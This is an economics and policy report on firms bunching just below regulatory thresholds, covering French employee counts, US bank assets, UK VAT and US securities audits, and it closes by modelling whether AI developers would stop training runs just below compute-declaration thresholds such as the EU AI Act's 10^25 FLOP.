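Garicano and colleagues inferred the total cost of the duties from the sizes that firms chose. They used tax returns covering about 2.2 million firms a year and focused on manufacturers. In a draft of the paper, Garicano, LeLarge and Van Reenen (2013) counted 416 manufacturers with 49 employees and 160 with 50. Firms also tended to stay at 49. In the published work, 12 percent of firms had 49 employees two years running, compared with 4 percent that stayed at 47 and 2 percent that stayed at 52.

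Their model starts from the idea that people differ in their talent for management. The most talented run firms, and everyone else works for them. A manager of ability α with n employees produces αn^0.8, so doubling the staff raises output by about 74 percent. If w is the wage, the firm's profit is

αn^0.8 − wn, with up to 49 employees

αn^0.8 − τwn − F, with 50 or more

where τ is a factor that makes every worker more expensive and F is a fixed cost. A manager who would like slightly more than 49 employees earns more by stopping there. More talented managers grow past the threshold and bear the cost, but they hire fewer people than they otherwise would. With less demand for workers, wages fall, so small firms can afford to expand and some employees start firms of their own.

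To estimate τ, the economists relied on a power law found in many countries, under which the number of firms falls steadily with size. In their data, the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^−1.8, so firms with 100 employees are about 3.5 times as common as firms with 200. In the model, the duties leave the exponent unchanged but multiply the number of firms at each size above the threshold by τ^−4. The best fit, for 41,067 manufacturers with between 10 and 1,000 employees in 2000, was τ = 1.023. The duties therefore cost a firm as much as a 2.3 percent tax on the wages of all its employees. With this value, the model predicts about 9 percent fewer firms at each size well above the threshold than the curve for smaller firms would.

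Most of the information in this estimate comes from firms far from the threshold, unlike an estimate of a rule's cost from its excess mass. It is therefore sensitive to small bends in the counterfactual distribution. If the duties accounted for a shortfall of only 5 percent, the estimated tax would be 1.3 percent. The estimate also depends on how quickly output grows with staff. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the estimated tax is 5.9 percent, and with 0.9 it is 0.7 percent.

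The fixed cost came out negative, at minus 0.94 of a worker's yearly wage. Garicano and colleagues suggest that firms gain a little from the staff records they have to compile. Adding the two parts gives

cost in yearly wages = 0.023 × n − 0.94

which is about 0.2 for a firm with 50 employees, or €6,700, and about 1.4 for a firm with 100. In these estimates the threshold is a small notch followed by a steady extra cost per worker.

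### Firms that appear just above 50

In the model no firm should choose between 50 and 58 employees, because every firm in that range would do better at 49. In the tax data such firms are scarce but do exist. Garicano and colleagues explain them mainly by error in measured size. Labour law, commercial law, social security law and tax law each define headcount slightly differently, so the figure on a tax return is not exactly the one that triggers each duty. They assume that

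recorded size = true size × e^ε

where ε is a random error that averages zero. The estimated spread of ε is 0.12, so about two thirds of firms that truly have 49 employees would appear in the data with between 43 and 55.

The recorded pile-up is then a bulge that begins in the mid-forties, and some firms appear in the gap above the threshold. But a random error of this kind spreads firms smoothly on both sides of 49, so it cannot by itself explain why the count drops from 416 to 160 between two neighbouring sizes. A drop that sharp suggests that firms know which side of the threshold their recorded number falls on.

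Garicano and colleagues also simulated a version of the model in which hiring many people at once is expensive. A fast-growing firm may then spend a year or two in the gap as it expands. They think both explanations are partly right but did not estimate the second.

### Who gains and who loses

The economists calculated the cost to the whole economy by comparing the estimated distribution of firms with one in which τ is 1 and F is zero. The result depends heavily on whether wages can fall. In their preferred case, high minimum wages and strong unions limit the fall in wages to 70 percent of what it would be in a fully flexible market, and the rest of the adjustment comes through unemployment.

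| Effect of the duties | Wages fully flexible | Wages adjust by 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pay of workers | −1.8% | −3.9% |
| Profits of firms above the threshold | −1.2% | −3.3% |
| Profits of firms that stop at 49 | +6.1% | +3.9% |
| Profits of smaller firms | +7.2% | +5.0% |
| Cost of compliance, share of GDP | 1.30% | 1.30% |
| Lost output, share of GDP | 0.02% | 2.15% |
| Total loss, share of GDP | 1.33% | 3.45% |

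In this model, workers lose the most from the duties meant to protect them, because firms demand less labour. Small firms gain because they pay lower wages and are exempt from the duties. Even firms that stop at 49 employees earn more on average than they would without the rules.

The 2013 draft instead put the tax at 1.3 percent and the loss at under 1 percent of GDP with flexible wages, or 4 to 5 percent with rigid ones.

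The table counts the compliance cost as pure waste, which is a strong assumption for a works council or a safety committee. Garicano and colleagues reasoned that workers who valued these bodies would accept lower pay at firms that have them, but they saw no fall in wages above 50 employees. They accept that the rules could still bring wider benefits, for example if fewer accidents reduced public health spending.

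The estimate of lost output depends on the 70 percent figure for wage flexibility. Garicano and colleagues say in the online appendix that they chose it so that unemployment in the model equals the gap between the French and US structural unemployment rates, 8.3 and 5.7 percent. This attributes the whole gap to the 50-employee duties, although the two labour markets differ in many other ways. Two other methods gave similar figures, 67 and 62 percent. The second comes from a French finance ministry model of how far wages adjust within two years. In the very long run, wages in that model adjust fully, which would put the loss closer to 1.3 percent of GDP.

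### Declared headcount against payroll records

Garicano and colleagues doubted that many firms simply lied about their size. Employers who lie to the tax or social security authorities risk heavy fines and prison, and in 2009 the state had 2,190 inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Firms just below 50 also invested more per worker, which suggests they made real adjustments. But underreporting may account for part of this difference, because a firm that has 52 employees and declares 49 appears to invest 6 percent more per worker than it does, and to be more productive.

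Askenazy and colleagues tested whether firms misreport their headcount by comparing tax returns with payroll records. French employers must file a payroll record for every employee, with the dates of each job and the hours worked, and errors can bring large fines. The headcount on a tax return does not affect the tax owed, and a wrong figure brings no tax penalty. The economists used the payroll records to calculate the same quantity that the tax form asks for, the average number of employees at the end of each quarter. For 2006, the declared figures have a large spike at 49, while the calculated figures have none. Other years show the same pattern. This kind of check requires two records that the firm cannot easily falsify together, and an authority checking AI training runs would need the same.

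If managers were just careless, mistakes would be about as common at 49 employees as at 50. But in data from 2002 to 2015, the share of firms that declared fewer employees than their payroll records show rose from about 50 to 70 percent around the threshold. The share understating by one employee jumps at a true size of 50, the share understating by two jumps at 51, and so on, with each of these understatements bringing the declared figure to 49. This pattern continues beyond 70 employees, but overstatements do not follow it.

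In 2016 Garicano and colleagues made their own comparison with payroll data and still found a jump, though a weaker one. They looked only at manufacturers in 2000 and counted employees on 31 December. The jump was smaller when they used full-time equivalents, which they attributed to the official calculation leaving out almost a quarter of jobs. Askenazy and colleagues recalculated full-time equivalents with those jobs included and found no jump in 2006. They covered firms in general and a later year, which may explain some of the disagreement.

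The sources also disagree about the quality of the tax data. Garicano and colleagues describe the headcount on tax returns as mandatory, accurate and available for essentially all firms. Mikayelyan and colleagues, who worked with more recent returns, describe it as optional, unchecked and missing from a third of them. They conclude that payroll sources should be trusted instead, which is convincing because the tax form carries no penalties.

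### Duties that follow the declared number

Legal duties depend on a firm's true size, but a firm may still have reason to understate its staff on a form that carries no penalty, because outsiders can see the declared headcount. Until 2020, a firm generally had to comply within a year once it had counted 50 or more full-time equivalents in at least 12 of the previous 36 months, which few outsiders could calculate. The declared headcount, however, appears in company accounts, and commercial websites publish a firm's size class for free. A trade union looking for firms without a works council would start there, and employees who wanted a council would probably look there too.

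Askenazy and colleagues used reports of workplace elections from 2009 to 2016 to identify which firms had a works council from 2012 to 2016, and matched the results with firm sizes. The share of firms that had a works council, or had at least tried to elect one, rose from about 25 to 60 percent as declared size passed 49, but hardly jumped at a true size of 50. Profit-sharing payments followed the same pattern. Some firms that declared exactly 50 employees had no council, perhaps because their managers thought the duty began at 51.

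Most of the spike at 49 therefore comes from firms understating their headcount. Understating does not seem to hold them back. Firms that did it were smaller and less commercially successful than others with 50 to 55 employees, but the size gap did not widen in later years. It should have widened if they had to stay small to keep their false figures plausible.

### What is left of the cost estimate

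These results make the spike weaker evidence that the duties are expensive. A large spike suggests expensive duties if firms have to give up three workers to get below the threshold, but if they only have to write 49 on a form, it is consistent with duties that are just a nuisance. Askenazy and colleagues also warn against estimates that assume full compliance, since about 40 percent of firms that declared just over 50 employees had no works council.

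The 2.3 percent tax estimate is less exposed to this criticism than the spike, because it comes mostly from the shortfall of larger firms, and a firm with 300 employees cannot claim to have 49. This is also why Garicano and colleagues obtained similar estimates from payroll data. The shortfall is real only if firm sizes would have followed an unbroken power law without the duties.

Mikayelyan and colleagues looked in the payroll data for a subtler effect, an excess of firms spread across a range of sizes below the threshold. They plotted the number of firms against firm size on logarithmic scales, which turn a power law into a straight line. They then fitted the line to firms with 12 to 150 employees, leaving out those with 30 to 70. In an average year, there were about 4,400 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than the line predicts. If all the extra firms had crossed the threshold, France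 would have had 15 percent more firms with 50 or more employees in 2018.

Growth rates offer some support. Between 2015 and 2018, 40 percent of firms with 36 to 39 employees reached 40, and 48 percent of those with 56 to 59 reached 60. Of firms with 46 to 49 employees, 39 percent reached 50, about 5 points below the average of the other two rates.

The threshold may therefore discourage some firms from growing long before they approach it, but the evidence is modest. The straight line is an assumption about firm sizes, and other influences could make the true distribution curve between 30 and 50 employees. The excess is also consistent with the model of Garicano and colleagues. If the duties remove a share of firms at every size above 50, a single line fitted to both sides will run below the counts just under the threshold.

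The firms could be avoiding the duties without giving up growth, for example by splitting into subsidiaries, buying machines instead of hiring, or using interns and apprentices, who don't count towards the threshold. Mikayelyan and colleagues looked for all three and found no sign of any near 50 employees. They had no suitable data on subcontracting, which earlier research found that French manufacturers used to avoid thresholds between 1984 and 2003. Splitting has legal limits, because a court or an agreement can declare several companies a single "economic and social unit" and add up their staff.

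### Innovation just below the threshold

A firm that wants to stay below 50 employees has less reason to develop products that would make it grow. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of firms that innovate drops just below the threshold. Firms there also innovate less than others in response to rising demand. An early draft of the paper used patent applications from more than 150,000 firms between 1994 and 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a US think tank.

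In a 2021 draft, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the duties reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4 percent, a loss equivalent to 2.2 percent of consumption. They attributed four fifths of it to firms innovating less, and the rest to the economy having fewer firms and more activity in small ones. Only incremental innovation fell, because an improvement that would take a firm from 49 to 53 employees brings in little and triggers the duties, while a breakthrough that would take it to 200 is still worth having.

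Askenazy and colleagues include this work among the studies that assume firms fully comply with the duties. They also found that firms which understated their size had performed worse for the previous five to ten years. If the innovation study uses declared size, its group just below the threshold would include weaker firms that really have more than 50 employees, which could explain part of the fall in innovation there.

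### The PACTE reform of 2019

The PACTE law of May 2019 delayed some of the duties that come with reaching 50 employees. Since January 2020, a firm has counted as above a threshold only after five consecutive years at or over it, and one full calendar year below resets the count. A firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 and stayed there would take on these duties in 2025. The delay applies to profit-sharing and other duties, but the labour code still has a separate way of counting staff for the works council. The law also raised the threshold for some other duties from 20 employees to 50, including the requirement to have written workplace rules, so more duties now start at 50.

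Mikayelyan and colleagues followed both sources through the reform. The second column of the table gives the number of firms declaring 50 or 51 employees for each firm declaring 48 or 49. Without a threshold, this ratio would be about 0.93 under the power law that Garicano and colleagues estimated.

| Year | Ratio in tax returns | Excess firms with 30–49 employees, payroll data |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.39 | 4,372 |
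| 2017 | 0.38 | 4,282 |
| 2018 | 0.41 | 4,137 |
| 2019 | 0.45 | 4,552 |
| 2020 | 0.48 | 3,649 |
| 2021 | 0.50 | 4,355 |
| 2022 | 0.52 | 4,792 |

The spike in the tax returns shrank but remained large. Half of the reduction since 2017 had come by 2019, before the new rules applied, so PACTE cannot be the whole explanation. Mikayelyan and colleagues suggest that the five-year delay made managers less anxious about declaring 50 employees. They also note that since 2018 the agency that collects social contributions has sent each firm an official headcount every year, which firms may have begun copying onto their tax returns. The timing fits the headcount explanation better, although they did not investigate either one.

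The excess of firms with 30 to 49 employees shows no lasting decline. Firms of all sizes, including those far from 50 employees, grew faster after 2020, which Mikayelyan and colleagues attribute to a strong job market.

The data end in 2022, before any firm that first reached 50 employees after the reform could have spent five years above the threshold. Because falling below 50 restarts the five-year count, a firm with 51 employees could go four years without the duties, drop to 49 for the fifth, and start again. If firms do this, the first sign would be an unusual number shrinking below 50 in 2024.

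## When does bunching appear at other reporting thresholds, and when does it not?

Bunching is usually strong where companies can easily change their measured size, and weak or absent where they can't. Three other thresholds broadly fit this pattern: the asset limits for US banks, the turnover at which UK firms must register for value-added tax (VAT), and the share value at which US listed companies need an extra audit.

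### US banks at $10 billion and $50 billion

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 regulated banks in tiers. A bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run annual stress tests, set up a risk committee with independent directors, report to a new consumer protection agency and accept a cap on the fees it charged merchants for debit card payments. Above $50 billion, it also faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and had to write a yearly plan for how it could be wound down if it failed.

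Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, found that before the financial crisis there were 1.09 banks with $10–11 billion in assets for every bank with $9–10 billion. After the Dodd-Frank Act, the ratio fell to 0.42. They found no such distortion at the placebo thresholds of $20 billion and $40 billion.

To turn the bunching into a cost, they treat regulation as a tax that takes a share τ of a bank's profit. As in the earlier example of firms near a threshold, the largest bank that shrinks, from assets A to the threshold T, loses as much by shrinking as it would by complying, which gives

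τ ≈ 1 − (1 + d)e^(−d), where d = ln(A/T)

This bank would otherwise have had an estimated $10.97 billion in assets, which makes d about 0.093 and τ about 0.4 percent. The cost is small even though the bank gives up about 9 percent of its assets, because τ is roughly d²/2 when d is small.

The duties that start at $10 billion therefore cost 0.41 percent of yearly profit, or about $650,000 for a $10 billion bank with average earnings. Those that start at $50 billion add 0.11 percent. A $50 billion bank pays for both, a total of $4.16 million a year, enough to employ about 52 compliance officers.

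Banks' own estimates are much higher. A survey by *Bank Director* magazine put the cost of the Act at 9.9 percent of profit, and one by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, put it at 1.8 percent. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflate such figures to win regulatory relief. They may be right, but bunching reveals only the cost of duties that begin at a threshold, so it misses the cost of any part of the Act that every bank has to obey.

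In 2018 Congress relaxed some of the rules, including the stress tests. The estimated cost at the $10 billion threshold, where the cap on card fees remained, fell by about half, and the cost at $50 billion almost disappeared. The data cover only six quarters after the change, but the banks and the measure of size were the same as before, so this is fairly direct evidence that bunching shrinks when a rule costs less.

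Banks can also adjust quickly by selling securities and letting short-term debt run off. The pile-up appeared as soon as the Act passed. Banks report their own assets, which the stress-test rule averages over four quarters and the cap on card fees measures at the end of the calendar year. A bank could in principle escape the cap by shrinking briefly each December. If some did, avoidance was cheaper than the model assumes, and the true cost of the rules is even lower.

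### UK firms and VAT registration

A UK business had to register for VAT once its taxable turnover passed a threshold, which rose from £58,000 in 2004 to £81,000 in 2014. A registered firm charges VAT on its sales and reclaims the VAT on its purchases, so the cost of crossing the threshold depends on its customers.

Suppose a firm sells £81,000 of services to households and spends £30,000 on supplies, including 20 percent VAT. If competition stops it from raising prices, registering for VAT leaves it £8,500 worse off, because it owes £13,500 on its sales and reclaims £5,000 on its supplies. If its customers are registered businesses instead, it can add VAT to its prices because they can reclaim it, so it gains £5,000 by registering, whatever its turnover.

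In *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues studied the tax records of nearly a million companies from 2004 to 2015. On average, 43 percent of companies below the VAT threshold had registered anyway, while others bunched just below it. The excess just below the threshold was 1.36 times the number of companies expected in a £1,000 band of turnover, as if every company up to £1,360 over the threshold had moved below it.

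That is a modest shift, about 2 percent of turnover, and the dip in the number of companies just above the threshold is small too. Companies that want to register have no reason to stay below it. The spike is also less sharp in the data because Liu and colleagues used turnover from corporation tax returns, which includes exports and exempt sales that don't count towards the threshold. They regard their estimate as a lower bound.

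They then split the companies by the share of their industry's sales that goes to households. Among companies unlikely to register voluntarily, the measure of bunching rose from 0.5 in the lowest quarter to about 1.4 in the highest. It reached 1.7 in the most competitive industries, where firms find it hard to pass the tax on. Among companies likely to register voluntarily, it stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 across the household-sales groups, with no clear pattern. The amount of bunching at the same threshold therefore depends on how much crossing it costs a company.

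Sales to households may also be easier to hide, since no business customer keeps the invoice to reclaim the tax. Liu and colleagues found hints that some companies illegally under-reported sales, but could not distinguish this from companies turning work away. The difference between industries could reflect how easily companies can hide sales as well as the cost of the tax.

VAT is a tax as well as a filing duty, so bunching at a VAT threshold is weaker evidence about pure reporting rules than bunching at a threshold where paperwork is the main burden. Finland's VAT threshold is closer to a pure reporting rule because it was only €8,500, and paperwork is a heavier burden for firms that small. Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen (2019), cited by Liu and colleagues, found substantial bunching there and attributed it mainly to compliance costs.

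### US listed companies at $75 million

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires an outside auditor to check a listed company's internal financial controls. Companies are exempt if their public float is below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, measured once a year, on the last business day of the second financial quarter. The company calculates it and decides which shareholders count as insiders.

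Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected public float from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015. He found no bunching before the Act. From 2003, he found 151 more company-year observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 predicted by the counterfactual distribution. This 13 percent excess implies that companies lowered their float by at most about $1.2 million.

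Nearly all of the excess dates from 2003 to 2009, when the exemption was temporary. The bunching faded after the exemption became permanent in 2010, even though that should have made a float below $75 million more valuable. So the audit had probably become less of a burden.

Dharmapala concludes that the results cast doubt on claims that these rules are very costly. He concedes that a small pile-up could also mean that float is expensive to adjust, but accounting research suggests that the expense is not prohibitive. Companies can lower their float by buying back shares, paying out more cash or releasing bad news before the measurement date. Dharmapala also reviews a 2016 study in which Gao found that companies facing higher audit costs counted more shares as belonging to insiders, a change in how they reported float.

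Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, reached a much larger figure from similar data. They found bunching at float thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million in the years when rules applied there, and none at placebo thresholds. They put the total cost of the rules at 4.1 percent of the median company's market value. A summary by Columbia Business School gives 1.2–1.8 percent for companies near some of the thresholds.

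The two conclusions differ largely because of how bunching is converted into a monetary cost. Ewens and colleagues found that companies reduced their float mainly by replacing shares with debt, without changing insider ownership, so they priced the adjustment at the cost of carrying too much debt. If a company can instead get its float below $75 million by classifying one more shareholder as an insider, the adjustment costs it almost nothing, and the same bunching would imply a far smaller regulatory burden.

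By one estimate, removing all the measured costs of regulation would raise the yearly chance that a private company backed by venture capital goes public from 0.95 to 1.4 percent. That increase would account for only 7.4 percent of the fall in the number of US listed companies since 2000.

### Cash deposits near $10,000

US banks must report any cash deposit over $10,000. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on several days. The bank doesn't have to add these deposits together for the cash report, so splitting deposits to avoid the report, known as structuring, is an offence in itself. Banks must also report suspected structuring above certain amounts.

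In one case that FinCEN describes, the owner of a limousine business made about 15 cash deposits in five months of 2007, all but two of them between $9,000 and $9,900. He was convicted over one transaction but acquitted on another structuring charge, so the pattern alone was evidently not enough to prove every charge.

Detection is easier for bank deposits than for mergers, because the bank sees the amount, date and branch of each deposit. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) describes screening software that catches structuring so readily that filing the reports is something of a nuisance. It also describes how criminals avoid having to split deposits by mixing their cash with the takings of a restaurant or concert venue.

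The table below omits cash deposits because prosecutions and alerts don't show how many deposits would fall just under $10,000 without the reporting rule.

### Which conditions go with bunching

| Threshold | Control over measured size | Who measures | Cost of crossing | Is avoidance punished? | Bunching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers, private targets | High, since price and terms are negotiable | Buyer and seller | Filing, delay, possible challenge | Disguising the price, yes; lowering it, no | Large: about a third more deals than expected just below |
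| US mergers, listed targets | Lower, since shareholders can see the share price | Buyer and seller | Same | Same | None detected |
| US dialysis clinics | Lower, if clinics sell at standard prices | Buyer and seller | High: probable order to sell clinics | Same | None detected |
| French firms, tax returns | Very high | Firm, unchecked | Works council and other duties | No penalty on this form | Large: 1,213 firms at 49 employees, 537 at 50 |
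| French firms, payroll records | Low, with one record per worker | Firm, worker by worker | Same | Errors can bring large fines | None at 49 |
| US banks, $10 billion | High, since securities are easy to sell | Bank | About 0.4% of profit | Shrinking is lawful | Large: ratio above to below falls from 1.09 to 0.42 |
| UK firms, VAT | Moderate | Firm | Thousands of pounds, or a gain | Hiding sales, yes; selling less, no | Modest: about 2% of turnover |
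| US listed companies, $75 million | Partial, since share prices move | Company | Outside audit of controls | Buybacks and borrowing are lawful | Small to 2009, then almost none |

Ease of adjustment is the best-supported explanation for where bunching appears, because two comparisons keep the rule the same and change only the measure or the type of company. French firms bunch in the figures they report on a form that nobody checks, but not in payroll records. Buyers of private companies bunch, while buyers of listed ones apparently don't. Large bunching can also occur without false figures, as with banks, which actually shrink and can do so cheaply.

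How much a firm loses by crossing the threshold also matters, as the VAT industries and the 2018 change to bank rules suggest, but it isn't the only factor. The dialysis chains had more to lose from review than almost anyone, yet they didn't bunch, perhaps because most of their purchases were exempt even at full price. French firms bunch heavily on a form where they may gain little by reporting 49 employees.

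The evidence on penalties is the weakest. The same daily fines apply to all three groups of mergers, but only one group bunches. In the French data, the record with the heavier penalties is also harder to falsify, so the two explanations can't be separated. Evidence from cash structuring suggests that making avoidance an offence works better when someone other than the person avoiding the rule records each amount, but without a count of deposits this is a guess.

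These eight rows come from five bodies of law in three countries, and rows under the same law are not independent. The conditions also overlap, and with so few cases no statistical test could separate their effects. A single well-studied exception could change the ranking.

### Studies that find nothing

Published research probably under-represents thresholds without bunching. An economist who plots company sizes and sees a smooth curve has no excess mass to estimate a cost from, and may move on to another rule. Nobody can count the studies abandoned this way. Asatryan and Peichl's 2016 paper on Armenia, *Bunching and Non-Bunching of Firms at VAT and Admin Thresholds*, has a null result in its title and was still a working paper when Liu and colleagues cited it three years later. This is only suggestive, because many papers take that long for other reasons.

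Researchers who compare companies on either side of a threshold have the opposite incentive, to find no bunching, because bunching would weaken their main comparison. The null results for listed targets and dialysis clinics both come from studies of this general kind. The test on listed targets was too weak to rule out moderate bunching, and an author who hopes to find none has little reason to look harder.

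We therefore can't tell from published studies what share of reporting thresholds produce bunching. Selective publication affects comparisons within one study less, because groups with strong and weak bunching are reported together. Liu and colleagues would have had a paper whichever industries bunched most, and Dharmapala reported both the years when bunching was visible and the years when it vanished.

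## Would AI developers stop training runs just below a declaration threshold?

Some developers probably would, if the run they wanted was only slightly above the threshold. Making a run a tenth smaller is easy and sacrifices little. But stopping far short of a much larger planned run could be worse for the developer than having to declare it. Training runs have also grown so quickly that many developers would pass a threshold without planning a run close to it.

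### Compute thresholds in law and in one draft treaty

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

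The Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when technical progress makes it out of date, but the version of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, kept it unchanged. The duties have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

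The US thresholds are ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It doesn't require developers to declare training runs, but they must publish information about a model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold.

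The 2023 federal order, Executive Order 14110, was closer to a true declaration rule. According to Heim and Koessler, it required companies to report planned as well as ongoing development and to share the results of safety tests. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call it the first real-world example of a compute threshold.

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, published a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the treaty body would monitor those runs. The cap is a tenth of the training compute at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk.

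| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Notice, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
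| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Published safety information, incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Notice of planned and ongoing runs, test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP, with a cap at 10^24 | Declaration and monitoring | Proposal |

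### Notice, rebuttal and designation in the EU

The EU is the only place in the table where a developer must now notify an authority because of a model's training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must do so within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming clear that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before they start the main training run, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 must keep monitoring its compute during training and for as long as it develops the model.

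Unlike an HSR filing, the notice does not start a waiting period, so an AI developer can keep training after notifying the Commission. The developer must reveal the run's size while the model may still be secret, although the Commission receives notifications through a confidential platform.

A provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, but it has to show that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safety measures as an argument, because it regards them as managing the risk rather than showing that it is absent. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, and it expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better chance of an exemption than one at 10^26, and its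 chance should improve as the leading models grow. This weakens the incentive to stop below the threshold for the developers who would give up the least compute by doing so.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this without knowing why a run stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas an agency applying the HSR anti-avoidance rule has to consider motive. A developer that stops just below the threshold therefore avoids the automatic presumption but may still have to meet the duties.

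Stopping a run just below the threshold is much safer for a provider than crossing it and not notifying the Commission. If a provider doesn't notify, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider, and the duties apply from the moment the model qualified. For a model below the threshold, the duties apply only once the Commission informs the provider that it has designated the model.

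### What a developer loses by stopping short

A simple model shows which runs a developer would cut. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any company. Suppose that the value of a run grows with the logarithm of its compute, so that each doubling adds the same amount, while the cost grows in proportion to compute. Let x be the size of a run as a multiple of the threshold, r the size the developer would choose without a rule, and S the cost of that preferred run. The net value of a run is then

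S ln x − S(x/r)

plus a constant that doesn't affect the choice. This is highest at x = r, where it equals S ln r − S. At the threshold, x is 1 and the net value is −S/r. By stopping there the developer loses the difference,

loss = S(ln r − 1 + 1/r)

and it stops there if this loss is smaller than the cost of the duty. For a preferred run that costs $100 million, the losses are as follows.

| Preferred run, as a multiple of the threshold | Loss from stopping at the threshold |
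|---|---|
| 1.1 | $0.44 million |
| 1.5 | $7.2 million |
| 2 | $19.3 million |
| 4 | $63.6 million |

A developer loses little by shrinking a run planned slightly above the threshold, because the last part of a run at its best size is barely worth its cost. A duty that costs $1 million would lead developers to shrink runs planned up to about 16 percent above the threshold, and one that costs $10 million would affect runs up to about 62 percent above it. As in the earlier example of firms near a size threshold, the affected range grows roughly with the square root of the duty's cost. Here, a tenfold increase in that cost widens the range about fourfold.

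The range narrows because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. If a developer expected a 50 percent chance of designation, stopping short would save it on average only $5 million of the duty's $10 million cost. It would then shorten runs planned at up to about 40 percent above the threshold, instead of 62 percent.

The same duty matters more at a low threshold, because its cost is larger relative to the cost of the run. A European Commission example allows a rough estimate of the run's cost. It assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second does useful work half the time. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the compute for a run costs about $11 million at the EU threshold and about $112 million at the US threshold.

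| Threshold | Cost of compute at the threshold | Runs cut by a $1 million duty | Runs cut by a $10 million duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | $11 million | Up to 45% above | Up to 2.6 times the threshold |
| 10^26 FLOP (US states) | $112 million | Up to 14% above | Up to 45% above |

The compute for a training run at the MIRI draft's declaration threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cost only about $11,000. If a declaration took $10,000 worth of staff time, that would be enough to make developers shrink runs planned at up to 2.6 times the threshold to just below it. The draft's threshold would cover many more small developers than the EU's, and the paperwork alone could change what some of them train.

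The model leaves out the costs of salaries, data and failed experiments, because a developer doesn't recover them by ending a run early. It probably understates the loss from stopping early for a company competing to have the best AI model, since a slightly weaker one could lose many customers. Pistillo and colleagues also point out that performance generally rises with compute but occasionally jumps. A developer that expected a jump just beyond the threshold would have a strong reason to continue the run.

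The cost of complying is even less certain, and it differs between developers. A company that already has a model above 10^25 FLOP has evaluators, security measures and a way to report incidents, so its next model adds little cost. A company crossing the threshold for the first time has to build all of this. Many open-source developers also lose an exemption, because the Act excuses them from the documentation duties only until a model poses systemic risk. If bunching occurs in the EU, it should be most common among developers with no earlier model above the threshold, especially open-source ones.

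### Easy to steer, but seldom close to the threshold

A developer has unusually good control over the size of a training run. The European Commission offers two ways to calculate it, and both consist of quantities that the developer chooses or can predict. The hardware method is

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × average utilisation

On the assumptions above, 10,000 H100 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over 23 days. A developer that planned a run 10 percent larger could stay below the threshold by stopping two to three days early. The other method suits many language models:

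compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, takes about 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. Training it on 16 trillion takes about 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The developer can make this cut without getting a counterparty to accept a lower price, dismissing employees or selling assets. Ease of adjustment best explained bunching at other thresholds, and in this respect training runs resemble the US banks more than the listed companies.

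Heim and Koessler nevertheless argue that compute thresholds have the advantage of being hard to circumvent, because using less compute generally makes a model less capable and so less risky. This is a good argument about large cuts, since stopping a run far below its planned size gives the public some of the protection that the rule was meant to provide. It is weaker near the threshold, where a developer can avoid the whole duty by giving up very little capability. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that rate it grows 10 percent in about 25 days.

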